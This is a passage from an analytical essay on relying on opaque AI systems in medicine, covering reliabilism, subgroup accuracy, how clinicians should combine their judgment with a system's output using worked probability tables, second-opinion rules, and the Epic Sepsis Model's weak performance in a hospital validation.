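Doctors have also believed plausible explanations that careful testing later showed to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but trials showed that it didn't. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. But in a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements were more likely to develop lung cancer and more likely to die than those who did not.

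Hatherley and colleagues accept that examples like aspirin are a powerful argument against banning opaque systems altogether. But these examples don't show that an opaque system is as good as one people can understand. If two painkillers were equally effective but researchers understood how only one of them worked, doctors would have some reason to choose that one, because they could better predict when it might cause harm.

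### Evidence that a system is reliable

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends computational reliabilism, the view that evidence of a reliable process, such as testing, can justify trust in an opaque system's results without insight into how it works. On this view, if a system for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that the dose it gives is right.

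The theory has to distinguish reliability from luck. If 1,000 worthless systems each guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, about one of them will get all ten right. It will still have only an even chance of getting the eleventh right. For a reliable system, by contrast,

$$P(\text{next results right} \mid \text{reliable process}) > P(\text{next results right} \mid \text{past success by luck})$$

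A doctor therefore needs some reason to think that a good record will continue. Durán and Jongsma adopt four "reliability indicators" from earlier work on computer simulations:

- *Verification and validation.* Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers test whether a result reflects a real feature of the problem or a quirk of the model.
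- *A history of successes and failures.* Engineers draw on what has and hasn't worked in designing, coding and running such systems.
- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists evaluate the system and its results.

They suggest transparency as a further indicator, which can add to the evidence but can't establish reliability on its own. At one point they call transparency necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it.

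Their main argument against depending on transparency is a regress. If a second program explains what the first one did, a doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against treating post hoc explanations as proof, but it has much less force against interpretable models, which don't need a second program to explain them.

In *Response to our reviewers*, a reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma (2021) say that their list of indicators is neither complete nor ranked, and that different indicators justify different degrees of trust. They would also accept a measure of the system's own uncertainty as an indicator. This makes the theory flexible, but it gives a hospital little help when the indicators conflict, as when a system scores well but experts think it has learned the wrong thing.

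*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses an extreme case of this conflict. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photos to separate criminals from non-criminals, and reported about 95% accuracy. When they assigned the labels at random, the network's accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán argues that the network's output would not justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because facial features alone are no basis for that conclusion, however accurately it sorts photos.

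A medical system could have the same fault. The model that predicted pneumonia from age, for example, might score well at a hospital where most pneumonia patients were old. Even Durán, a leading defender of relying on opaque systems, doesn't think a high score is enough. He now wants evidence that the software performs well technically, that it uses sound scientific concepts, and that the relevant experts have scrutinised it.

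### Believing a result and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma caution that a doctor may be justified in believing a system's result without being justified in acting on it. Their example is a system that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups can say they are putting safety first.

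A short calculation shows how they can accept the same prediction and still disagree. Let $p$ be the baby's risk of infection, $B$ the harm that early treatment would prevent if the baby became infected, and $H$ the harm that unnecessary antibiotics would do. Early treatment is better on average if

$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

Suppose the risk is 20%. A doctor who thinks $B$ is nine times as large as $H$ should treat any baby whose risk is above 10%, including this one. A doctor who thinks $B$ is only three times as large should wait until the risk is above 25%. Predicting infection more accurately would not settle how bad the side effects are compared with a delay.

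The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than it first appears to. A good record can justify using a result as evidence, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma want doctors and patients to make that decision together.

### Accurate answers and healthier patients

One weakness in London's comparison with drugs is that drug trials can measure what happens to patients, while many tests of medical AI measure only how often its answers are correct. Hatherley and colleagues cite the philosopher Thomas Grote, who argues that we can't infer better health from better diagnosis alone. A correct diagnosis may come too late to help, or the doctor may ignore it.

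A system can also be less accurate in clinics than in the laboratory. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes an older Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease. It was about 90% accurate on high-quality images, but many photographs taken in clinics were blurred, badly lit or off-centre. The system did much worse on these or could not read them at all, and it became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

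Opacity does not seem to be the cause of these problems, as defenders of relying on a good record can point out. An interpretable system would also have struggled with blurred photographs, and doctors could ignore its correct diagnoses too. Both kinds of system seem to need the same remedy, which is to measure patients' health in the places where hospitals will use them. This limits what London's comparison can support, because the tests of MIRA and Microsoft's MAI-DxO did not measure any patient's health. Their results are not yet comparable to the evidence for a drug that has passed a large clinical trial.

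### Patients the average doesn't describe

Even an excellent trial reports averages. Suppose a system is right for 97% of most patients but only 57% of a group that makes up a twentieth of the total. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 0.97 + 0.05 \times 0.57 = 0.95$$

A doctor who treats someone from the smaller group and relies on the 95% figure will be badly misled.

Researchers can report accuracy separately for each group, but only for groups that they think to check and that contain enough people. A patient also belongs to many groups at once. A system may do well for people over 80 and for people with kidney disease, yet the trial may have included few people over 80 with kidney disease.

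Understanding how a device works doesn't necessarily solve this problem. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and engineers understand it well. But Theunissen and Browning report that its developers tested it mostly on white people and that it often overestimates oxygen in people with darker skin. A 2020 study showed the extent of the error by comparing the readings with blood tests.

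Doctors can often learn more from who was in the training data than from how the network computes its answer. If a skin cancer system was trained mainly on pictures of light skin, a dermatologist has good reason to doubt its answer for a patient with dark skin, even if nobody can interpret the network's weights.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how serious a system's errors are. Imagine that one emergency-room system is wrong about 50 patients in 1,000, and each of them waits an hour too long. Another is wrong about only 20, but two of them die because it sends them home. The second system has the better accuracy score, but hardly anyone would choose it. Humphreys, whose definition of opacity is used in most of this debate, argued that a few terrible errors can undermine the claim that a system is reliable, even when they barely change its record.

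Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, calls this a compelling challenge and proposes several responses. If conditions have changed, people should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or engineers have adapted the system. For example, a face recognition program that fails when people wear masks may still be reliable for uncovered faces. If the evidence for a system's reliability is of the wrong kind, people should look for better evidence. If an error happened by chance, running the program again should usually give a different result. Rerunning the program won't help with a network that always gives the same output for the same input, because its errors will recur.

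Errors are hardest to prevent when nobody has thought to look for them. NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán suggests that doctors could have caught this by checking her medical history, but he concedes that checking every output would defeat the purpose of having the system, and that his proposals probably won't cover every serious error. A reliabilist can fairly answer that every source of medical knowledge makes serious errors, including doctors. But that answer requires comparing how much harm the system's errors and doctors' errors do, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

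### Mistakes that engineers can't trace

In 1996, an Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Because investigators could read the program, they were able to trace the failure to software reused from the Ariane 4, which had tried to store a number too large for the space available. Engineers may never find such a specific fault when a neural network misses a patient's cancer.

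But engineers could read the Ariane software, and the disaster still happened because nobody had adequately checked it against the new rocket's flight path. Doctors and regulators can also respond to some failures before they understand them. AstraZeneca's and Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccines prevented serious illness, but in rare cases people who had received them developed blood clots. A health agency can detect such a pattern by counting cases and warn the people most at risk while researchers are still looking for the cause.

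Hospitals could monitor an opaque system in the same way, and engineers could test whether a change to it reduces the errors. But this requires collecting many cases. If a system contributes to one unusual death, there may be no pattern to find, and nobody can promise the family that it won't happen again. An opaque system therefore needs closer monitoring than one whose faults engineers can trace, and hospitals should include the cost of that monitoring when they compare the two.

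### When a less accurate system might help more

Hatherley and colleagues argue that an interpretable system could sometimes be better for patients even if it is less accurate, because the benefit also depends on how doctors use its answers. They cite research showing that people are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice when they find it opaque.

Suppose an opaque system is right 92% of the time, an interpretable one 90%, and doctors alone 80%. Doctors follow the opaque system for 60% of patients and the interpretable one for 85%, and use their own judgment for the rest. If they can't tell which answers are wrong, the results are

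$$0.60 \times 0.92 + 0.40 \times 0.80 = 87.2\%$$

$$0.85 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.80 = 88.5\%$$

In this case, patients do better with the less accurate system. Hatherley and colleagues add that even if doctors' dislike of opaque systems is only a prejudice, designers have a reason to accommodate it, because a system can't help anyone if doctors refuse to use it.

A defender of accuracy could answer that hospitals should train doctors to follow the better system, or stop asking them to approve its answers. Doctors' stated preferences may also not predict what they do, as with the radiologists Gaube and colleagues tested. And patients may not share the doctors' preference. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to favor interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

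The argument shows that a less accurate system can lead to better care, not that it often does. It also doesn't apply where an interpretable model is just as accurate, which Rudin thinks is often the case. A hospital would then lose no accuracy by choosing the interpretable model, so it has little reason to choose the opaque one.

### What a doctor owes the patient

Another objection is that a doctor who can't give reasons fails in a duty of care, however accurate the system is. On this view, good care has to be effective and respect the patient's dignity and autonomy, and both require explanations. A patient who refuses to believe an upsetting diagnosis may accept it once the doctor explains the evidence. A patient who understands why a treatment is worth its side effects is more likely to continue it. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, patients have a right to ask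 questions about their health and have them answered. A doctor who merely repeats an opaque system's recommendation can't answer some of the most important of those questions.

This objection allows two exceptions. A doctor may use an opaque system for suggestions that the doctor can confirm independently, as a writer uses a spellchecker. A patient who is desperately ill and has run out of good options may also reasonably accept a recommendation that nobody can explain.

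The objection includes a reply to London's comparison with lithium. A doctor who prescribes lithium can't explain how it steadies the patient's mood, but can explain why this patient should take it. The patient has the condition the trials studied and resembles the people the drug helped. When an opaque system recommends a treatment, the doctor may not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. This difference seems to be the best reply to the claim that medicine already accepts black boxes.

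Holm reaches a similar conclusion for decisions that doctors and patients make together. He imagines a system that recommends removing both of a patient's breasts to treat her cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate and list the side effects, but can't say why it ranks this operation above less drastic ones. Holm thinks the patient needs that explanation to take part in the decision. He accepts, though, that elsewhere in medicine a clinician may sometimes defer to a system because of its tested accuracy alone.

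Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors need to explain the treatments, not the algorithm. If a system offers only one treatment and the patient gets no say, the problem is the lack of choice, and an interpretable system could cause it too. They want systems to rank several suitable treatments, so that doctor and patient can discuss the risks of each. They think doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and the input data are good, but don't need to become programmers. They compare AI to MRI scanners, which doctors use responsibly without fully understanding them.

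The comparison with MRI is only partly convincing. Doctors may not understand the physics of a scanner, but physicists do, and the doctor can examine the image and decide what matters in it. The point about choice is stronger. A doctor can explain the risks of each operation from published research, which will be enough for many patients, but not for one who asks why the system recommends the most drastic operation.

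Another reply, from *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, is that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI. Whether they do depends on how good the approximation is. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, warn about programs that write a plausible justification for whatever another system recommends. They compare such a program to a skilled rhetorician hired to defend all of a doctor's decisions. A patient who learned of this would have little reason to believe the rhetorician's arguments.

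### Trusting the people behind the system

Theunissen and Browning describe a woman whose cancer had been removed after gruelling chemotherapy. Her doctors urged her to have another round because a system predicted that this would make the cancer much less likely to return. They couldn't tell her how the system was trained, when it was last evaluated, which cancers it was most reliable for, or which factors it had relied on. They also paid too little attention to how miserable she had found the treatment.

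Most of her questions could be answered without looking inside the model. Theunissen and Browning call this sort of answer an "institutional explanation". Doctors learn from it what the developers wanted the system to do, which clinicians helped design it, how the developers tested it in practice, what values influenced its design, and who will check it in future. They think that accuracy scores and post hoc explanations are useful only to people who already have grounds for trusting the institution that produced them. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who points out that patients accept surgery because they trust surgeons' training, certification and peer oversight, not because a consent form lists the risks.

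The pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death shows how knowing what a model predicts can help. London argued that its prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. Theunissen and Browning doubt that a list of influential features would have cleared up the confusion, since it would have named only asthma. Doctors needed to know that the model was predicting deaths under usual care, not how sick patients would be without that care. Still, people found the problem only by using a readable model.

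The institutional view also explains how a system can stop deserving trust. Early in the Covid pandemic, many hospitals used an algorithm from the medical records company Epic to predict which patients would get worse, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when the alternatives were hearsay and studies that no one had reviewed. Eight months later, doctors knew more about the disease, and both the virus and the people catching it had changed, so hospitals needed new evidence to keep using the same software.

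Trust in the institution behind a system is a weaker reason to rely on it when that institution is selling the system. A company's account of its own care and competence is not independent evidence, since it can write a reassuring document without having built a good system. Regular audits help, but a hospital should have people outside the company do them. Even an honest institution can't tell a patient why the system made its recommendation in her case.

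### Transparency as a benefit rather than a condition

Lim and colleagues argue that transparency is valuable because it helps doctors improve, but they don't claim that it is necessary or that its benefits always outweigh its drawbacks. They call a system transparent if a practitioner can realistically find out what matters about how it reaches its output, either because the model is interpretable or because a very accurate explanation accompanies it.

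They call the main benefit of transparency "critical engagement". In one of their examples, a doctor plans one treatment and a transparent system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind. With an opaque system, she might have deferred to it and given the same treatment, but she wouldn't have learned anything she could use for her next patient.

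They also cite a real case involving patients whose hearts had stopped. An AI model linked survival after a particular form of resuscitation to creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to measure kidney function, so researchers included it in a new score for deciding who should receive the treatment.

An explanation can also be accurate but useless. Lim and colleagues discuss an imaginary system that recommends comfort care instead of chemotherapy partly because the patient plays badminton. The doctor can't tell whether playing badminton indicates something medically important or is a coincidence in the data. They respond that designers should make explanations clearer and doctors should learn how to use them, but they acknowledge that for the most capable models, an accurate explanation that people can understand may be impossible. The benefit of explanations also depends on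 doctors recognising bad reasons, and the clinicians who accepted heat maps over the bones often did not.

### What each side must concede

People who would rely on a system because of its good record have to accept that a high accuracy score is not enough. Computational reliabilism itself requires more, and the comparison with drugs works only for systems that have improved patients' health in trials. They should also accept that a patient can reasonably refuse a recommendation that nobody can give a reason for, especially when the choice depends on her values.

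Most critics of opaque systems already accept that some unexplained systems deserve trust, and the rest have to accept it too. Hatherley and colleagues say that opaque systems could bring substantial benefits. Blackman and Veerapen found a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Critics should also admit that interpretable systems need the same trials, and that choosing a less accurate interpretable system may harm patients whom the opaque one would have diagnosed correctly.

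The remaining dispute is about what a hospital should do when the opaque system is somewhat more accurate. London puts the burden of proof on anyone who prefers the simpler model, while Hatherley and colleagues deny that greater accuracy settles the matter. Either side could support its case by showing which system leaves patients healthier when doctors use it. That evidence would settle the choice for a task like detecting a tumour. It would be less decisive for the woman deciding about more chemotherapy, because she may have to choose between a longer life and a more bearable one.

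## What should a clinician do when the system disagrees?

A doctor judges a CT scan normal, but an AI system with an excellent record marks an abnormality on it. The record gives her a reason to take the mark seriously, but she still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. She could defer to whichever of the two performs better, ask another doctor, or treat both judgments as evidence and work out what they imply together. There is little official guidance on which to choose. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act and the World Health Organization both call for clinicians to be able to override a system, but neither specifies when they should.

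### Deferring to the better performer

*On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Grote and Berens, 2020) discusses a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about a possible skin cancer and are about equally confident. According to Pozzi and colleagues, Grote and Berens think deferring to the algorithm would seem reasonable because it probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Grote and Berens have reservations, since their paper is about what clinicians give up by using such systems. The philosophers Bjerring and Busch go further and hold that a doctor who follows the evidence will adopt a superior system's verdict, though they worry that this conflicts with patient-centred medicine.

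In 2012, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski proposed a general theory of deference, with human authorities in mind. Her main thesis, according to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces my other reasons and "is not simply added to them". Philosophers call this preemption. If my cardiologist believes I have a faulty heart valve, I should believe it because she does, and stop counting the fact that I feel fine as a reason to doubt it. If she believed the valve was healthy, I would have the same kind of reason to believe that.

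Zagzebski modelled this on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Two people who take a quarrel to an arbitrator agree to act on the ruling, and they defeat the purpose if each then weighs the ruling against their own view of who was right. I still have to judge whose authority to accept, and I can change my mind. If a sensible doctor suddenly told me to take 4,000 pills a day, I should stop treating her as an authority.

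*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the theory to machines and explains the main argument for it, which is based on track records. If a source is right more often than I am, I seem to do best by believing whatever it reports. If I reject its answer, or choose one halfway between its answer and mine, I risk moving away from the more accurate answer.

### What the less accurate judge adds

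A less accurate judge can still contribute to a decision, which the track-record argument doesn't take into account. Suppose that 10% of 2,000 patients have a disease. A system has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and a clinician has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 85%. Their errors are independent within each group, so among ill patients, and separately among healthy ones, the clinician is equally likely to be wrong whether the system is right or wrong.

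| System | Clinician | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 135 | 27 | 83% |
| Yes | No | 45 | 153 | 23% |
| No | Yes | 15 | 243 | 6% |
| No | No | 5 | 1,377 | 0.4% |

The system flags 360 people, of whom 180 are ill, so its "yes" alone means a 50% chance of disease. If the clinician says no, the chance falls to 23%. The same result follows from the odds:

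$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \frac{0.25}{0.85} \approx 0.29$$

Before the system or the clinician assesses the patient, the odds of disease are 1 to 9. The system flags 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones, so its "yes" multiplies the odds by 9, making them even. The clinician says no to 25% of ill people and 85% of healthy ones, so her "no" multiplies the odds by 0.29. The resulting odds of 0.29 to 1 correspond to a 23% probability of disease.

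If a clinician let the system's verdict replace her own, her estimate would stay at 50%. She would also lose information when they agreed, because two independent positives raise the chance to 83%. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) criticises Zagzebski's thesis partly for its poor handling of cases where a person and an authority agree, or where both hold a belief only to some degree.

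The track-record argument is still right that a clinician who had to side with the same party every time should choose the system. She and the system disagree about 456 patients, and the system is right about 288 of them, or 63%. But when they disagree, whichever one says the patient is not ill is usually right, 77% of the time when it is the clinician and 94% when it is the system. Calling a patient ill only when both say so gives the right answer for 1,908 patients, compared with 1,800 for the system alone.

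That rule would be dangerous for a serious disease because it misses 65 of the 200 ill patients, whereas the system alone misses 20. A 23% chance of cancer is a good reason for another test, even though the patient is probably healthy.

Preemption is more plausible for the people Zagzebski had in mind. A patient who knows no medicine has little to add to a cardiologist's opinion, so they lose little by discarding their own guess. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* rejects any general policy, whether always replacing our reasons with an authority's or always adding the two together.

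### Why not split the difference?

Averaging is simpler than multiplying odds. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" that adds together the probabilities a clinician and an algorithm each assign to the possible diagnoses, then rescales them. Family doctors seem to do something similar. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave British GPs descriptions of hypothetical patients and advice from a validated cancer risk calculator. On average, the GPs gave equal weight to their own judgment and the calculator's advice.

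Averaging the two estimates can come close to the correct probability when the clinician and the system disagree. In the example, the clinician's "no" alone implies a 3% chance of disease and the system's "yes" implies 50%. The average is 27%, and the correct figure is 23%. Averaging fails badly when they agree. The clinician's "yes" alone implies 36%, which averages with the system's 50% to 43%, about half the correct 83%. An average can never exceed the higher of two estimates, but two independent warnings should raise a doctor's estimate above what either implies alone.

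Another shortcut is to start from the clinician's own estimate and adjust it using the system's sensitivity and specificity. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, shows that this ignores how reliable the clinician is. If three clinicians with sensitivities and specificities of 70%, 80% and 90% start with the same estimate and get the same result from the same system, all three end up with the same new estimate, although the best of them has more reason to stand by her original view. Mishra notes that a formula that accounts for the reliability of both the clinician and the system needs a different starting point. The table uses how common the disease is among similar patients, which a hospital can often estimate.

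### When both make the same mistakes

The 23% figure assumes that the system and the clinician make errors independently. If an unusual scar looks like a tumour to both of them, they will tend to be wrong about the same patients, and her opinion will be weaker evidence of whether the system is right. For patients the system has flagged, the next table shows the effect of changing how many of the system's errors the clinician also makes, while the accuracy of each stays the same.

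| Share of the system's errors that the clinician also makes | Chance of disease if she says no | Chance of disease if she says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (25% of missed cases, 15% of false alarms) | 23% | 83% |
| 50% | 31% | 61% |
| 75% | 44% | 52% |
| 100% | 100% | 45% |

At 75%, her opinion hardly moves the estimate from 50% in either direction, and at about 81% it has no effect. The last row follows from the same arithmetic, though it looks strange. If every one of the system's false alarms also fools her, she never says no to a healthy patient the system has flagged, so any flagged patient she does say no to must be ill.

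Mishra calls a system like the one in the last row "strictly superior" because it gets right everything the clinician gets right, and more. The clinician should defer to it completely. She should defer only partly to a system that has better accuracy scores but is sometimes wrong where she is right. Mishra concedes that a large enough gap in accuracy could outweigh this difference between the two systems.

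A clinician can't judge how seriously to take a disagreement from sensitivity and specificity alone. She needs a record that shows, for each patient, what the system concluded, what clinicians concluded, and which conclusions were correct. Developers could compile one without having anyone use the system, by asking doctors to judge the same test cases. Most published studies report only separate scores for the system and the clinicians.

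Doctors and AI systems may make different mistakes. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) describes a radiologist's misses as mostly idiosyncratic, caused by fatigue or personal blind spots, while a model's misses affect whole groups of patients who were scarce in its training data. But the paper also notes that developers train diagnostic systems on labels from doctors. If those doctors commonly mistook one condition for another, the system may have learned to do the same. Grote and Berens's reason for deferring, that the algorithm learned from experts, is therefore also a reason to suspect that it shares the experts' errors.

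### Evidence the system may already have used

A clinician who disagrees with the system usually has a reason. Suppose a patient flagged by the system has a 50% chance of disease, but the clinician has seen a normal blood result, which is three times as common in healthy people as in ill ones. If that result is new information, it lowers the chance to 25%. If the system had already taken full account of it, the chance is still 50%, and lowering it would count the blood test twice.

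The clinician can often find out whether the system received the result, but because the system is opaque, she can't tell how much the result affected the output, if at all. Pozzi and colleagues add that this becomes harder to determine as systems take in more kinds of evidence. She knows that a program given only the scan didn't use anything the patient told the doctor, but a program given the whole record might have used almost anything in it.

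A clinician who disagrees with a human colleague can ask, "Did you see the blood test?", and the answer could settle the disagreement. Lange thinks that users who can't ask may assume that such a successful system has already considered whatever they know. They would then dismiss their own reasons more readily than they would with a human expert, sometimes including facts the system lacked. An AI system also doesn't hesitate or express doubt as a person might, so its users miss a common sign that a case is beyond an expert's competence.

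Lange therefore rejects preemption for AI. The output should be a "contributory reason", one that a clinician adds to her own reasons instead of substituting it for them. In practice, she defers by default to a system that has proved more reliable than she is, but she withholds or reconsiders deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated.
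- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- She has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

This checklist is useful, but it is closer to deference than Lange's description suggests. The clinician in the worked example is less reliable than the system and may have looked at the same scan. None of the four conditions clearly applies, so she would defer and put the chance of disease at 50%, even though her "no" should lower it to 23%. A second judgment can be informative without new evidence if the two judges tend to make different mistakes.

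The condition about new evidence is also the hardest to apply to an opaque system. It works best for facts that the system could not have received, such as how ill the patient looks. Lange suggests that a user could also give the system the missing fact and ask again, which is easy with a language model. Mishra suggests that the clinician first form an opinion using only the data the system had, compare it with the system's, and then add whatever else she knows. This reduces double counting, but a clinician who has just heard a patient describe his pain may struggle to judge his scan as if she hadn't.

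### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement". If an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the doctor in charge, she must get a second opinion from another physician. If the system agrees with her, nobody needs to do anything more.

One argument is that doctors resolve disagreements by exchanging reasons, which a machine can't do. A diagnostic system responds only to data, not to a doctor's arguments. If she could adjust its settings until the result looked sensible, she would just be making it match her own view. She is therefore left with a diagnosis she can neither confirm nor refute, and she alone is responsible for what happens next. A second doctor could discuss the case with her and share the responsibility.

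Kempt and Nagel compare the system to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before the doctor in charge can discuss it with him. They think she may not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. That seems right, but she would be foolish to ignore his diagnosis. The comparison supports treating the system's answer as evidence, and it shows that evidence can be valuable even when nobody can question its source.

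A second opinion can be very informative. Suppose another doctor, as accurate as the first and with independent errors, examines the 198 patients whom the system flagged and the first doctor cleared. A patient's chance of disease rises from 23% to about 60% if the second doctor diagnoses it, and falls to about 8% otherwise. Doctors with similar training probably share some errors, so the real changes would be smaller.

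A hospital that follows this rule and reviews only disagreements would miss cases in which the clinician and the system make the same mistake. Pozzi and colleagues describe this as "false confirmation", in which each wrong answer seems to support the other. Even if their errors are independent, 27 of the 162 patients whom both call ill are healthy. If the clinician shares three-quarters of the system's errors, the proportion rises to nearly half.

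The rule also fits treatment less well than diagnosis. For the 75-year-old with the small lung clot, Pozzi and colleagues observe that the system and the doctor are both cautious, since one guards against the clot and the other against bleeding. A second doctor might propose a third treatment, leaving the first doctor with more to resolve. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the disagreement could instead prompt a compromise, such as a short course of the drug. A compromise may be wise, but it isn't automatically safer. A short course may be too little to treat a dangerous clot, and it exposes the patient to a needless risk of bleeding if the clot is harmless.

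### Rules a hospital could use

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no single protocol can resolve every disagreement, because the causes are too varied. A hospital can still standardise how its doctors handle disagreements.

Where time allows, the clinician should record her own conclusion before she sees the system's. Her "no" lowers the chance of disease to 23% only if she reached it independently. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, warn that if the machine goes first, a physician could "reverse-engineer" a diagnosis to match. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has committed to an answer. The software also shouldn't receive her answer, because it may echo her, as the AI did in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Going first did not make doctors more accurate in that trial, so the rule's main benefit is keeping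 the two opinions separate. Hanhart and Zohar recommend it particularly for trainees, with a supervisor to arbitrate disagreements.

When the system disagrees, the clinician should return to the evidence before deciding which answer to accept. Hanhart and Zohar describe a study of three radiology departments in one hospital, where only one department's radiologists made a real effort to work out why an AI's reading differed from theirs. Those radiologists were reading chest CTs, so they could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier scans. Radiologists with a single X-ray of a hand had little to investigate, and they tended either to accept the output or to dismiss it. Before buying a system, a hospital should ask what doctors will be able to check when they doubt its answer.

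If the disagreement remains, the clinician should ask another doctor to review the case when the answer would change what happens to the patient. Sending every disagreement for review would mean reviewing 456 of the 2,000 patients in the example, or 23%. More than half of those have only a 6% chance of disease, which may justify a review for cancer but not for a minor condition. The second doctor should reach a conclusion before seeing the clinician's or the system's. The patient should hear about a disagreement that affects the choice of treatment, but *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* cautions that patients can't be expected to decide which of two experts is right.

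The same article recommends that doctors document why they accepted, modified or set aside the system's output. A useful note would name the evidence, for example "cleared because the shadow was already there in 2022", so that someone can later check whether it was a good reason. Hospitals should also ask for reasons when doctors agree with the system. If doctors have to justify only disagreement in writing, agreeing becomes the easier choice, and Bernstein's radiologists already followed more false alarms when they thought the AI's result would stay on file. Once the outcomes are known, these notes also provide the joint record that Mishra wants. Hanhart and Zohar point out that a system doesn't learn from being overruled if its developer has frozen the model, so the hospital needs some way to report such cases to the people who can change it.

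Emergencies need an exception, because a patient with a dangerous lung clot may not survive a wait for a second opinion. The hospital can weigh the harm of delay against the harm of unnecessary treatment beforehand, and set a risk threshold above which clinicians treat immediately. If the threshold is 10%, the patient in the example gets treatment whether the clinician uses the system's 50% or the combined 23%, so nobody needs to settle the disagreement first. If it is 25%, the clinician's "no" justifies waiting, because the combined estimate is below the threshold. She can then watch the patient closely and treat if the risk rises, and a colleague can review the disagreement once the patient is safe.

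## What must be shown before a system is relied on or allowed to act alone?

A hospital can set a sensible threshold for acting on a system's output only if it knows how often the system is right about that hospital's patients. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model without knowing this. The model, which the medical records company Epic had built into its software, repeatedly scored each inpatient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff when the score was high.

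In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. It had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. Patients had sepsis in about 6.6% of the stays, so 1,000 stays would look roughly like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alarm | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

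Only 12% of the alarms were for patients with sepsis. An alarm that went off at random in 181 of the 1,000 stays would have caught about 12 of the 66 cases, only about ten fewer than the model caught. Sánchez also reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63 for the model. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83.

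### Why nobody on the wards could tell

Doctors and nurses saw the 181 alarms, but the screen didn't show them the 44 cases the model had missed. When one of those patients developed a fever and falling blood pressure, a doctor diagnosed sepsis as usual and had no reason to think the software had failed. It was also hard to tell which alarms were false, because a warning is supposed to come before the disease is obvious. If a flagged patient got antibiotics and never became seriously ill, the alarm might have been false, or it might have saved the patient's life.

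The number of correct alarms also overstated the model's usefulness, because doctors had often started treatment without its help. In just 7% of the sepsis cases, the model flagged a patient whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics. Per 1,000 stays, it raised 181 alarms and identified about 5 such patients.

To find the error rate, someone had to collect the model's scores from every hospital stay, use one definition of sepsis to determine which patients had it, and compare the scores with those results. A doctor could not have found the rate by paying closer attention to individual patients.

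*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression model with fixed coefficients, a weighted sum of measurements that a statistician could have read, so opacity in the strict sense did not cause the problem. Hospitals couldn't inspect the model freely because it was proprietary. Even full disclosure might not have revealed the problem, since a list of weights can look medically sensible and still separate sick patients from healthy ones poorly. Readable models therefore need the same tests as opaque ones.

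### Testing in the hospital that will use it

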